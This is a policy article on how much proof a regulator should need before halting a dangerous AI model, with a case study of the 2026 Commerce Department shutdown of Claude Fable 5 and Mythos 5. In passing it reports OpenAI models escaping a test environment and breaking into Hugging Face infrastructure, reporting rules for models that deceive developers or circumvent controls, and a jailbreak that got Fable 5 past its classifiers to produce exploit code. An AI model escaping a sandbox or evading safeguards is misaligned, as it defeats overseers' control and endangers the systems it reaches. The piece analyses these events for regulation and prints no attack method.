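# How much proof a regulator should need before halting a dangerous AI model

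## What it takes to halt an AI model, and how proof and delay trade off

Lawmakers in the United States disagree about how a government should halt an AI model it believes is dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agency orders the halt first and courts review the order later. Under the AEGIS Act, a draft from the AI developer Anthropic, a federal judge must approve a halt. Supporters of quick action fear that a dangerous model will run for too long (a missed halt), while supporters of a judge's approval fear that officials will stop a model that was safe enough to run (a wrongful halt).

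A halt order is a binding order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an AI model. The evidentiary bar is what someone must show, and to whom, before the order takes effect. Meeting a higher bar usually takes longer, because stronger evidence takes more time to collect and a judge needs days or weeks to hear it. In the meantime the model either runs or stays off, and someone is harmed if that turns out to be a mistake.

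### What a halt order can stop

Most people use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, over the internet. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run, stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Those computers receive users' questions and send back answers, so the developer can withdraw access quickly, and every app that depends on the model loses it at the same moment. Hosted access is the easiest to halt, but halting it is also the most disruptive, because legitimate users, such as a hospital that built its software on the model, get no more warning than criminals misusing it.

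Blocking a release disrupts fewer people than halting a model already in use, because nobody outside the company relies on it yet. But the agency also has less evidence. It has test results and the developer's own risk assessments, but no record of how the public uses the model.

A developer may also run a model inside the company for months without selling it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A ban on releasing it would not have prevented the break-in. An order against internal use might have helped, but officials can check compliance only if they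 can inspect the developer's computers and records.

A model is harder to halt once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Each download puts a complete working copy on a machine the developer doesn't control, and the copy runs without any connection to the developer. People modify these copies, pass them on and store them in other countries. A regulator can order the developer and the large download sites to take the file down, which slows the spread, but nobody has a list of the existing copies or a way to switch them off. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists harder enforcement among the drawbacks of encouraging open-weight models. To prevent people from using a dangerous open-weight model, a regulator has to halt it before release, when the evidence is thinnest.

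### The parts of the evidentiary bar

A law that lets officials halt a model has to settle at least seven matters. Each can make the agency's task easier or harder.

| Part of the bar | What the law settles | Easier for the agency | Harder for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact or risk that permits a halt | A material risk of serious harm | Serious harm that has already happened |
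| Standard of proof | How sure the decision-maker must be | Reasonable grounds to believe | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Burden of proof | Which side must supply the evidence | The developer must show that the model is safe | The agency must show that it is dangerous |
| Decision-maker | Who issues or approves the order | The head of the agency | A federal judge |
| Timing of the hearing | Whether the developer gets a hearing before the halt | Hearing afterwards | Hearing first |
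| Duration | How long the order lasts | Until the agency lifts it | A few days, unless someone renews it |
| Court review | How closely a judge examines the agency's decision | The judge asks whether the agency acted lawfully and gave reasons | The judge weighs the evidence afresh |

Lawyers call the deferential review in the last row arbitrary-and-capricious review. They call a design court-first if a halt takes effect only after a judge orders it, and agency-first if the agency's order takes effect at once and a court reviews it afterwards.

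One row alone can give the wrong impression of how strict a bill is overall. If a law demands clear and convincing evidence but puts the burden on the developer, the developer must prove safety to that high standard, and the agency can win by raising doubts. If a law lets an agency act on reasonable grounds, but only through a provisional order that halts the model for five days, the agency has a low bar to meet but little power.

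Who bears the burden of proof matters because the developer holds most of the evidence. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly, and that the law does not authorize the state's emergency office to demand a technical investigation. An agency that must prove its case but has no power to investigate may lose because it cannot get the documents.

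The trigger and the standard of proof are easy to confuse, but the difference can decide whether an agency may halt a model. Suppose a model creates a 2% chance of a long regional blackout over the next year. If the law permits a halt only when a blackout is more likely than not, the agency loses, however good its evidence, because 2% is less than 50%. If the law instead permits a halt when it is more likely than not that the model poses a *material risk* of a blackout, the agency wins on the same evidence, provided that the decision-maker believes the 2% estimate and considers 2% material. The standard of proof is the same in both laws, but the second changes the trigger from the harm to the risk of harm.

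Risk triggers have a weakness too, because people can argue endlessly about whether they have been met. SB 53 is a reporting law rather than a halting law, but it contains both harm and risk triggers. Three of its four categories of reportable incident cover only physical harm that has already occurred; theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI objects that a developer cannot make that judgment with confidence. It would have the state list observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, and require a report whether or not anyone gets hurt.

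The same idea could serve as a trigger for a halt. Investigators can establish from computer logs that a model left its test environment, but they cannot get a probability of 2% from any log. However, a fixed list misses dangers that its drafters did not foresee, and a single escape is weak evidence about how bad the next one will be. LawAI would partly address the first problem by letting the state add categories without new legislation.

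### What American courts already allow

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing. Courts use a balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge to decide whether the hearing must come before the taking. In that 1976 case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before holding an evidentiary hearing. Under the test, judges weigh the private interest against the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help.

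A developer would point to its lost revenue and to how hard it is to judge a model without hearing from the engineers who built it. The agency would point to the harm that might occur before a hearing ended. This test could easily lead to different results for a three-day halt and a year-long halt, even on the same evidence.

When the danger is immediate, the Court has long let officials act before holding a hearing. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), city health officers demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they judged putrid and wanted to destroy. The storage company wanted a hearing first, but the Court held that the city did not owe it one because the owner could sue afterwards. In that lawsuit, the officials would still have to prove that the meat was unfit to eat.

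Congress later used a similar design for coal. A 1977 law told the Secretary of the Interior to order an immediate stop to surface mining that put the public in imminent danger. A district court held that parts of the law's enforcement scheme violated due process. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the stop orders, reasoning that the government may take a significant property interest without a prior hearing when swift action is needed. The law also required the Secretary to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief within five days.

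These decisions suggest that the Constitution would not require an AI agency to go to a judge before an emergency halt, though Congress could require it for policy reasons. However, Hodel was a challenge to the law as written, so it did not decide whether any particular stop order was fair. And while an inspector can smell spoiled poultry, the danger in an AI model is usually inferred from tests, and experts may disagree about the inference. That raises the risk of error, which under the Mathews test strengthens the developer's claim to a prompt hearing.

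If Congress chooses a court-first design, the next issue is what the agency must show a judge to get an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction lasts until the case is decided. Courts normally decide whether to grant one using the four-part test from Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008). The applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. In Winter, which concerned the effect of the Navy's sonar training on whales, the lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely.

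*Winter*'s requirement that irreparable harm be "likely" is hard to meet when an AI model poses a small risk of grave harm. A blackout with a 2% chance of happening is possible, but few people would call it likely. An agency could argue that exposure to a grave risk is itself an irreparable harm, but *Winter* gives that argument little support.

Government agencies do not get an easier test merely because they are agencies. In Starbucks v. McKinney (2024), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, wanted an injunction to make Starbucks rehire workers fired during a union drive in Tennessee. Some appeals courts had applied a two-factor test to the Board's requests, which Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional, Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* (2024) describes as "less exacting". The Supreme Court told them to apply Winter in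 full. It found no clear directive from Congress to do otherwise, according to Justia's *Starbucks Need Not Rehire Pro-Union Employees, Supreme Court Rules*.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented in part. Law360's *U.S. High Court Finds Winter Test Appropriate for NLRB Injunctive Relief* (2024) reports that she argued the majority had skipped the second step of an inquiry from Hecht Co. v. Bowles. In that 1944 case, the Court told judges to use their discretion in light of a statute's objectives.

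If an AI statute requires the agency to go to court but does not specify the test, the judge will probably apply Winter, which requires the agency to show likely harm. If Congress wants a material risk to be enough, it should say so explicitly in the statute.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic helps to explain why the difference between likely harm and material risk matters so much. Every figure in this example is invented.

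Suppose that halting a model for 30 days costs the developer and its customers C = $200 million in lost business, and that leaving it on might cause a single disaster that costs H. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, leaving the model on costs *p* × H on average. Halting costs less when *p* × H is greater than C, or equivalently when *p* is greater than C/H.

C/H is 20% for a disaster that costs $1 billion and 1% for one that costs $20 billion. Both are well below the ordinary civil standard of 50%, which would be right only if the halt cost half as much as the disaster.

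Suppose a judge needs 30 days to decide whether to halt a model that has a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster on any given day. The chance of no disaster is 0.995 for one day and 0.995^30, or about 0.86, for all 30. The chance of a disaster before the ruling is therefore about 14%.

With the $1 billion disaster, waiting for the judge has an expected cost of about $140 million. That is less than the $200 million cost of the halt, so waiting is better. With the $20 billion disaster, the expected cost of waiting is about $2.8 billion, or 14 times the cost of the halt. The court, the model and the daily risk are the same in both cases, so the larger harm alone changes the better design from court-first to agency-first.

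An agency will rarely know that a model is this dangerous. Suppose it believes the model has a one-in-ten chance of carrying the 0.5% daily risk and a nine-in-ten chance of being harmless. The chance of disaster over the 30 days then falls from 14% to 1.4%. For the $20 billion disaster, that is still above the 1% threshold, and a halt is justified unless the agency puts the chance that the model is dangerous below about 7%. So an agency can be right to halt a model that is probably safe. For the $1 billion disaster, even certainty about the daily risk would not justify acting before the judge rules.

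A provisional order helps because it reduces C. At the same rate of loss, a five-day halt costs about $33 million. If a judge can review the central evidence within those five days, the developer avoids most of the cost of a wrongful halt, and the public is not exposed to the model during the review.

### What the sums leave out

The example assumes that C, H and *p* are known. But there is no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate *p*, and the two sides' experts may well give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

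The rule is also very sensitive to H. An official who claims that a model might cause $2 trillion of damage needs a probability of only 0.01% to justify a $200 million halt, and hardly any developer could prove that the risk is smaller than that. The C/H rule gives sensible answers when a careful official applies it, but a careless official, or one with a grudge against the company, could use it to halt almost any model.

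A halt may also fail to prevent the harm. Users may switch to an equally dangerous model from another company, or copies of the weights may already be circulating. If the halt prevents only half of the expected harm, the thresholds double, from 20% to 40% and from 1% to 2%.

Some of the omitted factors favour acting early. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, and may be essential when a harm arrives too fast for any later remedy. Death is irreversible, whereas a developer can usually switch a halted model back on. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn, however, that prevention requires officials to predict harms, and that rules based on such predictions may be too broad for a technology with as many uses as AI.

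These calculations also leave out behaviour. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow gives the most thorough treatment of it in *Burden of Proof* (2012), where he asks how strong evidence should have to be if the aim is to make society as well off as possible. He found surprisingly little earlier work on the question. Courts mostly defend the 50% standard by saying that a mistake in favour of one side is no worse than a mistake in favour of the other, which Kaplow thinks is a poor reason. Doctors decide whether to operate by considering what surgery would do for a sick patient and what it would do to a healthy one, not just whether the illness is more than 50% likely.

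Most of Kaplow's argument concerns penalties for things people have already done. Someone considering a harmful act will weigh the chance of getting caught, the chance that a tribunal will find them liable, and the size of the penalty. Requiring less proof makes a finding of liability more likely, so it deters more harmful acts. It also raises the risk for people who do harmless things that look suspicious, and some of them will give up useful activities, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. The right threshold balances the harm prevented by deterrence against the benefits lost to chilling, and it can be far above or below 50%. Kaplow favours a low threshold when the harmful acts do extreme damage, they are easy to deter, and there is little useful activity to chill, and a very high one when all three conditions are reversed.

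Decisions about future conduct, such as licences and injunctions, call for a slightly different calculation. Consider the cases in which the evidence is only just strong enough for a ban, and let *p* be the share of them in which the activity really is harmful. Banning a harmful activity saves the harm H but gives up the benefit B that the activity would have brought. Banning a harmless one just loses B. The threshold is right when the two sides balance:

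*p* × (H − B) = (1 − *p*) × B

If B is the same for harmful and harmless activities, this simplifies to *p* = B/H. This is the C/H rule from the worked example, where the loss from halting the model (C) is the benefit of running it (B). Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, where an examiner should want to be much surer of an applicant who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver.

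A halt order is what Kaplow calls a mixed case, like the loss of a driving licence, because it stops future harm and also changes what people do beforehand. A developer that expects easy halts may take more care before a release, but it may also run fewer safety tests, since a worrying result could become the agency's strongest evidence for a halt. Kaplow advises adding both sets of effects together in mixed cases. For frontier AI, the extreme possible harm favours a low standard of proof, while the great value of the legitimate activity that a low standard might deter favours a higher one. Kaplow's framework identifies the quantities that matter, but he admits that the evidence needed to measure them is not readily available, and for AI it hardly exists.

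Kaplow thinks a very high threshold may be best when officials misuse their power, because a government can concentrate its resources on one opponent and may even fabricate evidence. He adds that when the target is a corporation, civil proceedings can serve an overzealous official almost as well as criminal ones. But nobody can tell in advance which cases are abusive, so the high threshold has to apply to honest cases too.

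This is a serious argument for caution about agency-first laws, but it is less clear that it supports a high standard of proof. An independent judge, a short expiry date and a duty to publish reasons also make abuse harder, and none of them requires the government to be more certain that a disaster is coming. Requiring near-certainty would stop even an honest agency from acting on a 2% risk of something terrible.

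### Who answers for which mistake

The government could let victims sue instead of halting models. Steven Shavell developed the standard economic account of this choice. In the simplest version of his model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability *p(x)* of an accident that costs *h* falls as the company spends more. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, *x* + *p(x)h*. If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, it faces the same total and chooses that level of care without a regulator.

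The result fails if the company cannot pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls this the judgment-proof problem. A company with $500 million in assets that might cause a $20 billion disaster can lose at most one-fortieth of the harm, so it has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to engage in risky activities. Large AI developers have far more assets than that, but the harm from a bad enough disaster would exceed any company's assets.

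In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party might be unable to pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and administrative cost. For frontier models, two factors favour liability, because developers know more about their models than any agency does and lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs. The other two favour regulation, because developers might be unable to pay and might escape suit if nobody can trace a cyberattack or a poisoning back to a particular model. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints in important ways. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) used a formal model and found that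 neither tool is always better and that it generally helps to use both.

In Shavell's model, the regulator makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge. Schwartzstein and Shleifer later built a model in which courts also err, so the best arrangement depends partly on how competent each institution is. That seems the right way to think about a halt that needs a court's approval first. A judge can catch the agency's errors, but a judge who has never seen a model evaluation will also add some.

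Liability and halt orders are parts of a wider system that must hold both the developer and the agency accountable. The developer answers for harm through damages, fines and the loss of permission to run its model, while the agency answers for its use of power through published reasons, court review and time limits on its orders. Strengthening one kind of accountability does not provide the other. Requiring a court hearing before a halt protects a developer from a hasty official, but it does not compensate anyone the model injures during the hearing. Heavy damages for AI disasters would not help a developer whose safe model an agency had switched off for political reasons.

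The government's side has its own version of the judgment-proof problem, because the $200 million loss from a wrongful halt falls on the developer and its customers rather than the agency. They will seldom recover it, since federal law bars most damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions. In the Chicago poultry case, the court assumed that the owner could sue afterwards and win if the inspectors were wrong. An AI developer's only remedy might be a ruling that lifts the order, so how soon a court must rule matters a great deal to the developer. On the invented figures above, a wrongful halt costs about $33 million if the ruling comes in five days and $600 million if it comes in 90.

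## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the U.S. government had never explicitly stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model. Congress had passed no law for halting dangerous models, so officials used an export-control law, which let them act at once and left courts very little room to review the order afterwards.

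### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

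Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Nolan's sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's different account, in which Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

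On Friday 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the models down. A person close to the company told Politico that officials first contacted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon, and that he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later. Over three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, Amodei argued that the officials had misunderstood a narrow problem. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), little more than five hours after the first contact. Both models were off by midnight.

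The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national-security threat before that day, and that Commerce gave it a 90-minute deadline. A senior White House official called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

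### The letter and the reasons behind it

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at Commerce, uses such letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a type of transaction. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS fairly often sends them to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, about particular customers in China, but it had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

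The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use. BIS can therefore act before any harm occurs, and the regulation sets no standard of proof for the risk. In practice, Anthropic bore the burden of proof, because the models would stay off until it persuaded Commerce to grant a licence or withdraw the letter.

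News agencies that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Reuters, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick had noted a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported that he had given no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires but didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

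The jailbreak had dominated the phone calls, but Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the government's concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had to work out for itself which report they were relying on. Commerce published neither the letter nor its evidence. Semafor reported, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

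The fullest official explanation came a month later, when Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS under secretary, testified before a House committee. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed this order, and said the law didn't require them to.

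Four House members from both parties had already asked for that evaluation. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, they asked what evidentiary thresholds Commerce had applied, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

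### Why a limit on exports ended access for everyone

Under U.S. export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This applies even to an Indian engineer working in Seattle on a work visa. Anthropic would therefore have had to check each user's nationality in real time, rather than just block foreign internet addresses. It had no reliable way to do this, especially since the check had to include people who reached the models through another company's software. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to fix the jailbreak.

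It is hard to see what Anthropic could safely have done other than turn the models off for everyone, because the letter included criminal penalties and the company had no time to build a nationality check. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company.

Commerce's power to restrict access at all is doubtful. The rule on deemed exports applies to a "release" of technology. *Harvard Law Review* argues that Anthropic has released nothing, because a customer who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model's weights, code or design. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release. On this reading, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign users inside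 the United States.

Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* counters that people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests a second reply, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, though he also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many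 members thought existing law did not cover it.

### The review that Anthropic could have sought

A company can usually challenge a federal agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask for arbitrary-and-capricious review. But section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from that act, including its provisions on judicial review. A court might still hear a claim that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The due-process balancing test might have helped Anthropic with a constitutional claim, since it had received no hearing and the order had no end date. But a judge deciding either kind of claim would not ordinarily ask whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order. A rule reprinted in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 756.3* also allows the government to show classified evidence to a reviewing judge without showing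 it to the company.

Anthropic could also apply for a licence, or perhaps appeal within the Commerce Department. Bureau of Industry and Security rules let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by most of the bureau's administrative actions ask the under secretary to reconsider. The under secretary, Kessler, had joined some of the talks before the order, according to NDTV, and his superior had signed it.

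There is no public sign that Anthropic used any of these routes. It negotiated instead, and its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether using a model is an export or whether Commerce had enough evidence.

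### What ended the restrictions

The restrictions ended after negotiation and a technical fix. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

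Lutnick described the preceding two weeks as work "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Commerce had published no test for approval, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier met a standard or whether other concessions mattered more. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these promises might make future models safer, but a company whose best product is switched off indefinitely would find it hard to refuse officials' requests, whether or not they were useful.

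### What the shutdown prevented and what it cost

The public evidence that the shutdown reduced a danger is weak, but most of what is public comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer. When the company tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all found the same ones. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. These models stayed on the market throughout the shutdown. If Anthropic's results are right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from anyone, including a Chinese intelligence service.

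However, those tests cover only what Amazon had found by 11 June. Officials may have feared that someone would extend the technique until it unlocked the abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Neither side has published evidence that would settle how likely that was. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weaker, but CAISI's own assessment isn't public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

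The shutdown caused several kinds of harm that are hard to add up. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could switch to older Claude models, but businesses had to find and reroute every tool that called Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to begin that work at once. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, so the order also interrupted safety research. Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue in its statements. The company, valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove notes that investors now had to consider that the government might turn off its models again. Some disruption outlasted the shutdown, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests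 than the old one did.

### How critics and the government read the episode

The government's defenders argue that it acted on a credible warning and tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes the warning more believable, since an investor has little to gain from a false alarm about its own investment. Even a small chance of a very damaging cyberattack could have justified a short halt. But this argument would apply equally to any other model with the same ability, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict such models.

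Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the government needed better legal tools. In announcing a bill to give officials a dedicated shutdown power, he said that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Export law was also a poor fit for the danger because it restricts access by nationality, while a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied with the order and kept Fable 5 running for Americans, including any criminals using the jailbreak.

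The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the order restrained speech. It argues that AI tools express their developers' views and choices and give users countless ways to express themselves, so a single official who can shut down a model without public explanation has a dangerous power over speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone may speak, and requiring a licence to offer a model resembles one. In a partial precedent, Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), an appeals panel held that licensing the export of encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another.

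However, Commerce was worried about what Fable 5 could help people do, not what it expressed, and governments generally have more freedom to regulate the function of software than its message. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech or, if they are, whose. The objection is stronger against the breadth of the shutdown, which cut off essays and legal drafts as well as exploit code. If courts accepted Cato's view, an agency would probably have to justify every halt order with stronger evidence and show that a narrower step, such as blocking one kind of request, would not have worked.

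The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, is less opposed to the power itself. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a clear, temporary power to restrict models. The center worries that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whichever law officials use, and possibly to give itself the power to override a restriction. Disclosure and court review could have helped within 18 days, but Congress seldom moves that fast, so an override would be more useful against a long restriction. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

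### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Suspicion about the government's motives stemmed largely from an earlier dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of a company's products in defence work, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The designation came from a disagreement over procurement, not a finding that a model was dangerous, and the public could still use Claude. But after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which made it harder to believe that the June decision was purely technical.

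Anthropic challenged the designation in federal courts in California and Washington. In late March, about a month after the announcement, a judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) says a judge "tossed" the Pentagon's directive, which overstates a preliminary ruling. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a second statute while it reviewed the case, leaving Anthropic with only partial relief. By late June supporters of Anthropic were urging the court to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing in a brief quoted by MLex that the administration was using national-security powers to punish a company for how it configured its product. The Center for American Progress described the litigation as still under way in August.

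The export restrictions lasted 18 days. If a lawsuit against them had produced its first ruling after a month, which is quick for a federal court, the models would already have been available again.

### The voluntary review offered ten days earlier

The White House had taken a gentler approach in an executive order on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch. It told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

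The framework didn't yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5, though the company had already let U.S. officials and outside testers probe the model's safeguards. A dispute over a jailbreak does much less damage before release than after, but a pre-release review can still miss flaws. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch, yet Amazon's researchers found a new jailbreak within two days after it launched.

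After June, developers had more reason to volunteer. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the order's pathway. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so the public still doesn't know what a model must do to pass.

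## The FRONTIER Act, under which the agency acts first and courts review later

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a dedicated power to halt AI models, which it lacked in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model immediately. No court could consider whether the model was dangerous until the Secretary issued a second, final order, which might come 45 days later or not at all.

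### How a halt power got into the bill

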